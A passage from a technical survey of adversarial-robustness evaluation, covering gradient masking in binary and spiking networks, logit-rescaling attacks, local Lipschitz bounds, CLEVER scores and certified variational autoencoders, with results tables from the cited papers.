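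Everything in this example is of moderate size, so neither more precision nor a different scale would help. The cross-entropy fails here as well, since with two classes its gradient has the same direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* proposes margin decomposition attacks, which make use of the two terms separately. Following the wrong logit alone leads straight to $x=-2$. (Oddly enough, 32-bit rounding at gaps between 17 and 103 has the same effect, because it deletes the correct logit's term.)

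*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) checked for numerical causes in image classifiers with an added front end that resisted gradient attacks. It recorded the gradients during 50-step PGD on 500 images from each of three datasets and compared them with those of ordinarily trained models. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and in both kinds of model only 10% to 30% of the entries were below 0.01 in absolute value. Underflow is therefore an unlikely cause, but the sizes of the entries alone don't show whether two logits made opposing contributions to the gradient.

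## Quantised networks and temperature scaling

Networks with binary weights are an early case of false robustness that researchers blamed on how layers pass gradients back. Quantisation restricts the numbers in a network to a few values, which saves memory and computation. In the extreme case, every weight is −1 or 1, and some networks also round each unit's output to one of two values. A 2018 paper by Galloway, Taylor and Moussa claimed that quantised weights make networks more robust to gradient attacks. Gupta and Ajanthan later tested whether that robustness was real.

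An attacker can still compute an exact gradient for a network with binary weights, because the weights are constant during an attack. But a rounded activation is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the attacker needs a substitute slope. Gupta and Ajanthan trained their binary-activation networks with straight-through estimation, which backpropagates through the rounding roughly as if it were not there.

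### PGD on binary networks

The attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers used an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly. The last column is for PGD with rescaled logits and one random start, and it gives a result for each of two ways of choosing the scale.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Rescaled PGD |
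|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

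Before rescaling anything, Gupta and Ajanthan checked for gradient masking. More iterations did not strengthen PGD, and no step size brought the binary networks' accuracy to zero. Adversarial images made by attacking a full-precision network of the same design fooled the binary network more often than a direct attack did, so PGD was missing damaging inputs. Enlarging the perturbation budget showed no sign of masking, and they attributed this to PGD's random start.

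"Improved Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks" attributes the vanishing gradients to poor signal propagation. The input gradient is the error signal multiplied by the transposed Jacobian, and either factor can make it vanish.

### Two ways to choose the scale

Their remedy multiplies all logits by a positive number $\beta$ before the softmax. This is temperature scaling, with $\beta$ as the inverse of the temperature. It preserves the order of the logits and therefore the predicted label, but the gradient becomes

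$$\nabla_x L=\beta\,J^\top e(\beta),\qquad e(\beta)=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta z)-y,$$

where $y$ is the vector with a 1 at the correct label. If $\beta$ is very large, the softmax saturates and $e(\beta)$ vanishes. At $\beta=0$ the error signal is as long as it can be for a correctly classified image, but the factor $\beta$ makes the gradient zero. A useful scale lies in between.

Network Jacobian scaling starts from the idea of dynamical isometry, in which all singular values are close to 1. It sets $\beta$ to the inverse of the mean singular value of $J$, estimated from 100 test images, so that the mean singular value of $\beta J$ is 1. The error signal may still be tiny after this, so a second step keeps the correct class's probability at least $\rho$ below 1. With $n$ classes, and with $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(n)}$ as the largest and smallest logits, it is enough that

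$$\beta<\frac{1}{z_{(1)}-z_{(n)}}\,\ln\frac{(n-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

Gupta and Ajanthan used $\rho=0.01$. For ten classes the logarithm is then 6.8, so the rescaled logits may span at most 6.8.

Hessian norm scaling chooses the $\beta$ that maximises the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. It has no such threshold to set. The intuition is that a large Hessian makes the gradient respond to small input changes, which requires signals to pass through the network both forwards and backwards. The attack tries 100 values of $\beta$ at the first step and keeps the best one for the rest of the run. The search takes little computation because $J$ does not depend on $\beta$. An FGSM attack on one image took 0.093 seconds with the search and 0.015 seconds without it.

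In a ReLU network with two classes, Hessian norm scaling resets the gap between the logits to about 2.4, much as Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss resets it to 1. Away from the bends, the Hessian is $\beta^2J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$, where $p$ is the vector of rescaled probabilities. If the correct logit leads by $\Delta$ and the wrong class has probability $q=1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$, the Frobenius norm is $\beta^2q(1-q)$ times the squared length of the gradient of $\Delta$. That length does not depend on $\beta$, so the norm is largest at $\beta\Delta\approx2.4$, whatever the singular values are.

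### Where rescaling helped

On CIFAR-10, Gupta and Ajanthan attacked five architectures with binary weights. Ordinary PGD left accuracies between 9.11% and 47.32%, and both rescaled versions reduced all five to 0.00%. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 4/255 and 10 steps, rescaling lowered the highest accuracy from 25.71% to below 3%. Single-step attacks also improved. Adding Hessian norm scaling to FGSM lowered the binary-weight ResNet-18's accuracy from 40.49% to 2.51%.

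Scaling strengthened the attack only slightly on adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under attack for a full-precision ResNet-18 was 48.73% with plain PGD, 47.17% with Jacobian scaling and 48.54% with Hessian scaling. For three versions with binary weights, scaling lowered accuracy by a further 0.5 to 2 percentage points. A fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 made the attack much weaker, raising the full-precision network's accuracy to 61.27%. Adversarially trained networks tend to have small logit gaps already, and shrinking those gaps further flattens the softmax, so the gradient spreads over all the wrong classes.

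The quantised networks tested on ImageNet showed no gradient masking. Networks with fully binary weights perform poorly on ImageNet, so designers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the layers in between. Gupta and Ajanthan report that ordinary FGSM and PGD broke these networks completely and that rescaling the logits made no difference.

### What one scalar can change

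$\beta$ multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so it cannot change the condition number. Gupta and Ajanthan note that in a ReLU network without biases, a single scalar has the same effect as a separate scalar for each layer. By the same reasoning, those separate scalars would not change any layer's condition number either.

The attack succeeds on every image without changing the condition number, so better conditioning cannot explain its success. Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements on 500 correctly classified images indicate what did change. Each cell of the table gives the value before and after Jacobian scaling. The relative spread is the standard deviation of the singular values divided by their mean, computed here from the published figures.

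| ResNet-18 network | Mean singular value | Relative spread | Length of error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.09 → 0.95 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.009 → 0.466 |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 0.52 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 1.11 | 0.233 → 0.235 |
| Binary weights | 35.3 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.006 → 0.537 |
| Binary weights and activations | 1.11 → 0.22 | 1.77 → 3.01 | 0.009 → 0.120 |

(The spread can change in this table because $\beta$ may differ between images and the figures pool them all. For any single image it stays the same.)

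The Jacobian of the network with binary weights had large singular values, so it amplified the error signal during backpropagation. Scaling made the Jacobian smaller, but the attack improved because the norm of the error signal grew almost 90-fold. The large singular values probably did harm in the forward pass, where they pushed the logits so far apart that the softmax saturated. In a last layer with 512 inputs and weights of ±1, each logit is the dot product of the features with a weight vector of length $\sqrt{512}\approx 23$, which training cannot shorten. This would also explain the ImageNet result, since a full-precision last layer can learn smaller weights.

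The network with binary activations is even harder to reconcile with the original explanation. Gupta and Ajanthan state that their methods bring the mean singular value closer to the ideal of 1, but Jacobian scaling moved this network's mean from 1.11 to 0.22. Accuracy under attack still fell from 8.57% to 0.03%.

Another version ignores the Jacobian and sets $\beta$ from the bound on the error signal alone. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights, accuracy under attack was 9.61% with $\rho=10^{-15}$, 0.04% with $\rho=10^{-9}$, and 0% with $\rho=10^{-5}$ or more. For ten classes, these three values limit the span of the logits to 36.7, 22.9 and 13.7. Only the last is below 16.6, the gap at which 32-bit arithmetic starts rounding the top probability to 1. PGD with the DLR loss, which skips the softmax, also reduced this network's accuracy to 0.00%. The DLR loss was less reliable on the VGG-16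 with binary weights, where accuracy under APGD was still 8.23%.

The mean length of the input gradient can be similar in two networks even when PGD fails far more often on one of them. Before scaling, it was 0.227 in the binary-weight network and 0.242 in the ordinary one, which PGD broke completely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the sign vector of a gradient without zeros has length $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. The mean length of the sign vector was 43.9 in the binary-weight network and close to 55.4 in the others. If each gradient was either entirely zero or had no zeros, about 21% of the images had a zero gradient in the binary-weight network. PGD had failed on 29% of the images that this network classified correctly, so zero gradients could account for most of the failures.

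The success of temperature scaling therefore suggests that the main cause is a saturated softmax, which results from badly scaled weights. It does not show that ill-conditioning is harmless in general, because an attack on a classifier needs only one perturbation that changes the label, and it can reduce accuracy to 0% while missing far more damaging directions. Temperature scaling also does not help with autoencoders, which have no softmax at the output. Rescaling their reconstructions would change only the gradient's size, which does not affect a scale-invariant update.

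### Eight-bit networks

Gupta and Ajanthan tested their attacks only on binary networks, but expected them to expose networks with several bits per number as well. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on small devices, states that heavily quantised networks mask gradients because the derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. This explanation applies to rounded activations but not to rounded weights.

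Milder quantisation need not cause masking. *AERIAL* (2026) attacked simulated 8-bit versions of networks that classify brain recordings. These versions were made either by rounding after training or by training with rounding in place. Direct attacks left accuracies of 22.57% and 22.52%, while attacks computed on the full-precision network and transferred to the 8-bit ones left 22.78% and 22.70%. If the 8-bit gradients had been uninformative, the transferred attacks should have lowered accuracy clearly further than the direct ones. The gradients of the network trained with rounding also pointed in almost the same direction as the full-precision gradients, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

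### Spiking networks and substitute slopes

In a spiking neural network, each unit adds its inputs over several time steps to a running total called the membrane potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the unit outputs a 1 (a spike) and resets. Otherwise it outputs 0. The slope of this step function is zero on both sides of the threshold, so exact backpropagation would give every image a zero gradient, and scaling the logits could not change that. Training and attacks therefore both rely on a surrogate gradient, which keeps the step function in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass.

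An attacker can use a different surrogate curve from the one used in training, and the choice can greatly change the attack's success rate. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) ran APGD with seven surrogates on the same trained networks, changing only the backward pass. On a spiking VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, the attack succeeded on 94.6% of images with an arctangent surrogate and on 17.4% with a "fast sigmoid". On a CIFAR-100 network trained with a form of adversarial training, success ranged from 26.2% to 95.9%. No surrogate was best in every case, so relying on a single one is risky.

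One response is to try several surrogates on each image and count the attack as successful if any works. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) did this with FGSM on a published defence. Accuracy was 45.01% with the training surrogate, 36.91% with the strongest single alternative and 32.80% with the whole set. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) does the same and warns that reusing the training surrogate can give a false sense of security.

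Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, instead adapt the surrogate during the attack. A sharp curve resembles the true step, but its slope is almost zero for any unit that is not close to its threshold. A flat curve passes more gradient but describes the step less accurately. If $u$ is a unit's distance from its threshold and $\gamma$ the sharpness, their arctangent surrogate has slope

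$$g(u)=\frac{\gamma}{2\left[1+(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\gamma u)^2\right]}.$$

They measure vanishing at distance $u$ by the share of the area under $g$ that lies closer to the threshold than $u$, which is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\gamma|u|)$. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the true step it is 1 at every distance above zero. This measure is a concave function of distance, so its average cannot exceed its value at the average distance. To keep the average below a limit $A$, it is enough to set

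$$\gamma=\frac{2\tan(\pi A/2)}{\pi\,\mathbb{E}|u|}.$$

With $A=0.87$, the sharpness is about 3.1 divided by the unit's mean distance from its threshold. This gives about 6 for a mean distance of 0.5 and 31 for a mean distance of 0.1. The attack keeps a running average of this distance for every unit, time step and image. In practice it also adds a term for the variation in distance, which makes the curves somewhat flatter.

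On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, APGD with the training surrogate succeeded on 75.38% of images. The adaptive surrogate raised this to 84.06%, and a new update rule with momentum and clipped steps raised it further to 88.44%. The new rule brought no improvement with the training surrogate. With triangular surrogates, success was 75.11% for the training version, 81.07% for the best fixed sharpness and 89.53% for adaptive sharpness, so part of the gain came from choosing a better fixed sharpness and part from adapting it. For a network whose units have no reset and learn their own thresholds, success rose from 78.49% to 98.56%. An older attack was slightly ahead when the input itself consisted of random spikes.

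The number of steps changed the ranking of earlier attacks. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) match the width of the surrogate to the spread of the membrane potentials and report better results than previous attacks. At 100 steps, Wang and colleagues found this method weaker than the plain training surrogate (69.31% compared with 75.38%). They suggest that earlier comparisons, which used 10 steps, favoured attacks whose loss rises quickly at first. With their own surrogate, the loss began to level off only around 1,000 steps.

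In spiking networks the gradient is lost between the layers, which supports a part of the signal-propagation account that binary weights do not support. The loss is caused by the slopes in the matrices $D_k$, and the weight matrices $W_k$ may be well-conditioned. Adapting each unit's slope changes the entries of $D_k$ separately, so, unlike scaling all the logits by a common factor, it can change the direction of the gradient and the condition number of the backward pass.

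This makes it difficult to assess claims that sparse gradients make a network robust. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that targets units near their threshold, because a small disturbance can flip them. The defence also makes gradients sparser, which lowers the maximum strength of an attack according to the paper's theory. Having fewer units near the threshold could make the network more robust, but it also leaves less gradient for an attack that uses a fixed surrogate. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) also attributes weaker attacks to sparse input gradients, and examines gradient norms to rule out masking. In Gupta and Ajanthan's binary-weight network, however, the average gradient norm looked normal while PGD was failing on more than a quarter of the images.

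## Local Lipschitz constants and what an attack can reach

A gradient describes a network at one input, but the perturbation budget allows an attack to use any input in a ball around it. The local Lipschitz constant over that ball limits how much any such attack can change the network's output, including attacks nobody has tried.

### A ceiling and a floor

Let $\Lambda$ be the local Lipschitz constant of the network $f$ over the ball of radius $c$ around $x$. The output change is the sum of many small changes along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$:

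$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt .$$

No Jacobian on this line has a norm above $\Lambda$, so the output cannot move by more than $c\Lambda$. In the other direction, an attack that achieves an output distortion of $D$ proves that $\Lambda$ is at least $D/c$. If $U$ is any computed upper bound on the constant, then

$$\frac{D}{c}\le \Lambda\le U .$$

A tester usually knows $D$ and $U$ but not $\Lambda$, because computing it exactly is NP-hard for neural networks. With $c=0.1$, $D=2$ and $U=1{,}000$, the worst possible distortion is between 2 and 100. Either a weak attack or a loose upper bound would produce a gap like this.

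The sigmoid plateau from the earlier example has both kinds of error. Its output is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(40x-16)$ and its clean input is $x=0$.

| Budget | Clean slope × budget | Largest possible output change | Local Lipschitz constant | Constant × budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $4.5\times10^{-7}$ | $6.0\times10^{-6}$ | 0.00025 | 0.000025 |
| 0.2 | $9.0\times10^{-7}$ | 0.00034 | 0.013 | 0.0027 |
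| 0.3 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.018 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | 0.50 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | $2.3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.98 | 10 | 5.0 |

At a budget of 0.5, default Adam got stuck at a distortion of $5\times10^{-9}$, which shows only that the Lipschitz constant is at least $10^{-8}$. The distortion is this small because the attack failed. But the ceiling $c\Lambda=5$ is also five times too high, even though it uses the exact constant. An attack can reach $c\Lambda$ only if the network stretches the perturbation by the full factor $\Lambda$ along the whole line and keeps moving the output in the same direction. This sigmoid is steep only in a short stretch around $x=0.4$, so no attack can reach the ceiling.

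### The slope at the input and the slope nearby

The Jacobian norm at the clean input is $4.5\times10^{-6}$, while its maximum over the ball of radius 0.5 is 10. *ALMA* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2025), a paper on attacking autoencoders, treats the two as the same. It defines the attacker's goal as maximising $\|J\delta\|$ with the Jacobian at the clean input, and calls the norm of that Jacobian the local Lipschitz constant. This is a fair approximation if the Jacobian barely changes within the budget, but not on a plateau, where the attacker cannot tell from the first gradient that the slope is two million times larger at $x=0.4$.

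The ceiling $c\Lambda$ depends only on the largest singular value. The condition number measures only how unevenly a layer scales its inputs, yet *ALMA* also treats a high condition number as a sign that a network is vulnerable.

### Multiplying the layers

The usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the rules for combining constants: they multiply when one function follows another, add when the network sums two branches, and combine as $\sqrt{\Lambda_1^2+\Lambda_2^2}$ when it concatenates two outputs. A skip connection around a layer with constant $\Lambda$ therefore has a constant of at most $1+\Lambda$.

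The product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the largest singular value of the chain, and it is exact only when each layer's strongest output direction lines up with the next layer's strongest input direction. In the three-layer example, $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$ have norms 3, 2 and 1, so the product is 6, but the largest singular value of the chain is only 4.03. For the pair $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.01)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,10)$, the product is 100 and the largest singular value is 0.1. Small errors also multiply with depth. If each of ten layers inflates the bound by a factor of 1.5, the bound is about 58 times too high.

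The product's second weakness is that it ignores the input. In the plateau example, the product is $10\times4\times\tfrac14=10$, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds a quarter. This value is exact for a budget of 0.4 or more, but about 40,000 times too large for a budget of 0.1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the norm of a single layer by power iteration, which approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early gives a number too small to serve as an upper bound. They add an error term that covers the shortfall with a probability of at least 20% for each random start. Using 128 random starts and keeping the largest result brings the chance of failure below one in $10^{12}$.

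### Certificates for classifiers

For a classifier, an upper bound on slope turns into a guarantee that the label cannot change. Let $g_j(x)=z_y-z_j$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over class $j$, measured in logits. The label survives as long as every lead stays positive, and a lead can shrink no faster than its slope allows. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved that no perturbation with a $p$-norm below

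$$\alpha=\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\min_{j\ne y}\frac{g_j(x)}{\max_{\|u-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla g_j(u)\|_q},\ R\right\}$$

can change the label. The norm $q$ satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$. An $L_2$ budget goes with the Euclidean length of the gradient, and an $L_\infty$ budget with the sum of its absolute entries. The cap $R$ is there because the slope bound holds only inside the ball over which it was taken. A larger ball raises the cap, but it may also include steeper slopes.

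A two-class version of the plateau example shows how much the local constant improves the certified radius. The correct logit is fixed at 0.5 and the wrong one is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(40x-16)$, so the label changes at $x=0.4$. Dividing the correct logit's lead of 0.5 by the slope at the clean input would put the change at a distance of about 110,000. The largest slope anywhere, 10, certifies a radius of 0.05. The local formula, with the best choice of $R$, certifies 0.32.

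Hein and Andriushchenko give a similar reason for preferring local constants. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, and a global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The certificate is exact for linear classifiers, but for neural networks they worked out the required slope bound only for a single hidden layer, because the amount of computation grows quickly with more layers.

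Tsuzuku and colleagues used a global Lipschitz constant instead of a local one so that they could handle deeper networks. If a perturbation $\delta$ moves the logit vector by at most $\Lambda\|\delta\|$, the difference between two logits changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\Lambda\|\delta\|$. The label therefore cannot change while $\|\delta\|$ is smaller than the top logit's lead over the runner-up divided by $\sqrt2\,\Lambda$. To enlarge this certified radius, they added $\sqrt2\,c\Lambda$ to every wrong logit during training, where $c$ is the target radius. This keeps the loss high until the correct logit leads by at least that amount.

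### How much of the gap belongs to the bound

Tsuzuku and colleagues then split the gap between certificate and attack into three factors, using a small convolutional network. The attack was DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

| Network | Computed bound ÷ global constant | Global ÷ local constant | Attack distance ÷ radius from local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
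| Ordinary training | 39.9 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, the median certified radius was 0.012 and the median DeepFool attack distance was 0.97, about 80 times larger. Nearly all of this gap comes from the computed bound. After Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was 1.02, larger than the median attack distance for the ordinary network.

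The split is less certain than the total because the true global and local constants were unknown. Tsuzuku and colleagues substituted the largest gradients they could find, which are lower bounds on those constants. If they missed a steeper region, part of the 39.9 belongs in the other columns. The last column also combines the effect of a weak attack with the slack that would remain even with an exact constant, and the data are not enough to separate the two.

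The gap between the certified radius and the attack results was even wider in a 16-layer residual network trained on photographs of house numbers. Lipschitz-margin training certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the network still classified 55% of the images correctly at a distance of 0.5, about 17 times that radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues ran the attack for 100 iterations without restarts, so a stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations and narrowed the gap.

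The loss an attack reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a Lipschitz constant can give an upper bound. When the two nearly agree, both are close to the true value. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) prove that the average loss under attack is at most the clean average loss plus the budget times the loss function's Lipschitz constant. They compared this bound with the loss that PGD reached on 100 random Gaussian kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to stored examples. The two values nearly agreed for all 100, so no other attack could have done much better than PGD. But Gaussian kernels with a wide bandwidth are very smooth, which helps both the attack and the bound, so such close agreement is not assured for deep networks.

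### CLEVER and gradient masking

If the exact constant is too hard to compute and the product bound is too loose, one can try to estimate the constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which does this from random samples. It draws batches of points from the ball around an input, computes the gradient of the lead at each point, and keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper endpoint as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the lead divided by this estimate, capped at the ball's radius.

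The score does not depend on any particular attack, and it is practical to compute for ImageNet classifiers. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change it, because the lead and the gradients grow by the same factor. But the score only estimates a lower bound on the safe distance, so the true safe distance may be smaller than the score. Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER fails under the same conditions as gradient attacks.

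Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding each input value to one of, say, 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes the network's behavior, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point, so CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with narrow ramps. The function is then Lipschitz continuous, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of ever sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small.

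As a ramp narrows, its slope grows without bound, and so does the true local Lipschitz constant, but the outputs an attacker can reach stay almost the same. Even a correct value of the constant would then certify only a radius close to zero, which is safe but uninformative.

Goodfellow also objects that CLEVER can fail in ordinary software, where the gradients of saturated sigmoid units can round to exactly zero, as Brendel and Bethge had found. CLEVER does not detect this, so a good score may mean either that the network is robust or that the estimate failed.

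Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They always compute gradients from the logits, so a saturated softmax does not matter. They sample many random points, so some are likely to fall outside a small masked region. For a staircase or similar transformation, they use an approximate backward pass that skips the transformation, much as straight-through estimation skips rounding. Athalye and colleagues had used this technique to break defences. Weng and colleagues also describe CLEVER as a tool for designers who know what their network contains.

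They tested the reply on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two transformations that block gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The table gives average scores for three choices of wrong label over 100 randomly chosen images, excluding those the network misclassified.

| | Second most likely label | Random label | Least likely label |
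|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduced bit depth | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising sharply, so the approximate backward pass works when the tester knows where the staircase function is. Goodfellow had already granted that a user aware of the problem might get reasonable estimates. But the estimate can still fail silently, as he argued, because using the logits does not help when units inside the network are saturated. Weng and colleagues themselves say that the estimate depends on backpropagation working.

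Random sampling can also miss a steep region even when there is no numerical problem. Suppose the plateau classifier has 3,072 inputs, but its output changes only along one direction. A random point in the $L_2$ ball of radius 0.5 typically lies only about 0.009 from the centre along that direction. The largest distance in 20,000 samples is about 0.036, where the slope is roughly $2\times10^{-5}$. CLEVER would therefore estimate a constant of about $2\times10^{-5}$ instead of 10, and its score would be the cap of 0.5, although the label changes at 0.4. A gradient attack with normalised steps would move directly to the label change. Whenever an attack achieves a ratio $D/c$ above an estimated constant, the estimate is too low.

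*On Extensions of CLEVER* also derives a certificate from curvature. The certificate uses the length $b$ of the lead's gradient at the clean input and the largest norm $a$ of the lead's Hessian in the ball. For a lead of $\gamma$, the certified $L_2$ radius is $(\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}-b)/a$, again capped at the ball's radius. In the one-input plateau classifier with a ball of radius 0.5, this gives a certified radius of 0.08 instead of 0.05. The practical version also estimates $a$ from samples, so it can fail in the same way. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the average scores from both methods were about one-seventh to one-quarter of the distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

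### A certificate for variational autoencoders

A certificate for an autoencoder must bound how far an attack can move the reconstruction. For a deterministic autoencoder, the output distortion is at most $c$ times the product of the encoder's and decoder's Lipschitz constants. A VAE's reconstructions differ from run to run even without an attack, so *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) bounds the probability that the clean and attacked reconstructions are more than a distance $r$ apart.

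Suppose the encoder outputs a mean with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}$ and adds noise with a fixed vector $s$ of standard deviations. The attack shifts the mean by at most $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}\|\delta\|$, so the expected squared distance between the two latent samples is at most $\Lambda_{\text{enc}}^2\|\delta\|^2+4\|s\|^2$. (The noise term could be $2\|s\|^2$, so the bound is slightly looser than it has to be.) The decoder stretches this distance by at most $\Lambda_{\text{dec}}$. Markov's inequality then limits the probability of a change larger than $r$ to at most $\eta$, provided that

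$$\|\delta\|\le\frac{1}{\Lambda_{\text{enc}}}\sqrt{\frac{\eta\,r^2}{\Lambda_{\text{dec}}^2}-4\|s\|^2}.$$

Barrett and colleagues derive a second radius from a tail bound on the noise and use the larger of the two. They can fix all the quantities in the formula before training, so the guarantee covers every input.

In the experiments on handwritten digits, $r$ was 8 and $\eta$ was 0.5. With $\|s\|=0.1$, the formula certifies a radius of 0.22 when both constants are 5 and 0.053 when both are 10. The guarantee is modest, because a distance of 8 corresponds to changing every pixel of a digit by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even larger changes are allowed in up to half of the samples. The product of the two constants can also greatly overestimate how much the encoder and decoder together stretch an input. For the encoder $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,1)$ and decoder $\mathrm{diag}(0.001,\,1)$ from the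 earlier example, the product is 10, but the pair stretches no input by more than a factor of 1.

Barrett and colleagues compared the certified radii with radii measured by the maximum damage attack. The measurement starts with a large perturbation budget and lowers it until several randomly started attacks all fail. Every measured radius exceeded the certified one. But a weak attack would pass this check easily, because it fails at larger budgets and so makes the measured radius larger. The check could have exposed an error in the theory, but it gives little information about how far the certified radii fall below the true ones.

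Smaller Lipschitz constants gave larger measured radii but worse reconstructions. The useful range was about 5 to 10. With smaller constants the reconstructions were too poor, and with larger ones the constrained VAEs were about as robust as a standard VAE. The size of the noise mattered much less than the constants.

Noise may still affect the constants themselves. Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, argue that a noisier encoder pushes training towards a smoother decoder, and call this a soft Lipschitz constraint. In their inequality, the variance of a decoder output is at most the squared Lipschitz constant times the squared size of the noise. This gives only a lower bound on the constant, so it cannot certify anything by itself.

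### Layers that keep gradients at full length

Holding every layer's norm at 1 controls the product bound, but it also prevents any layer from restoring the length that an error signal loses to small singular values and inactive ReLUs. If half the units in each layer are inactive, the signal keeps only about 3% of its length after ten layers, even when all the weight matrices are orthogonal.

Barrett and colleagues avoid both losses with methods they take from Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019). The first is to make every weight matrix orthonormal, so that its singular values are all 1. They do this with Björck orthonormalisation, which in its simplest form repeats the update

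$$W\leftarrow W\left(I+\tfrac12(I-W^\top W)\right).$$

Each repetition replaces a singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Barrett and colleagues used three repetitions for most of training and 50 at the end. To give a network of $K$ layers a Lipschitz constant of $M$ instead of 1, they multiply each layer's output by $M^{1/K}$. Li and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to convolutional networks.

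The second is GroupSort, an activation function that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it turns $(3,\,1)$ into $(1,\,3)$. Sorting only reorders the values, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix, whose singular values are all 1. Sorting the pair $(y,\,0)$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ as the larger entry and keeps the negative part of $y$, which a ReLU would discard, as the smaller one. According to Barrett and colleagues, Anil and colleagues also showed that norm-constrained networks can represent fewer functions if their activations reduce the norm of gradients.

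In an encoder built this way, with no layer wider than the one before it, backpropagation multiplies the length of every error signal by exactly $M$. The largest singular value at the clean input, the local Lipschitz constant and the product bound then all equal $M$, and the output cannot plateau as a sigmoid does. It can still fold back on itself. For example, a zigzag function with slopes of 1 and −1 and a height of 0.1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, but an attack with any budget can change its output by at most 0.1.

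The standard VAE tested by Barrett and colleagues used ReLUs and unconstrained weights, while the certified ones used GroupSort and orthonormal weights, which preserve gradients. Shrinking gradients were therefore more likely to weaken the attack on the standard VAE, which would make its measured radius too large. The certified VAEs still had larger measured radii on average, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their advantage.

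## Attack objectives for autoencoders that use intermediate layers

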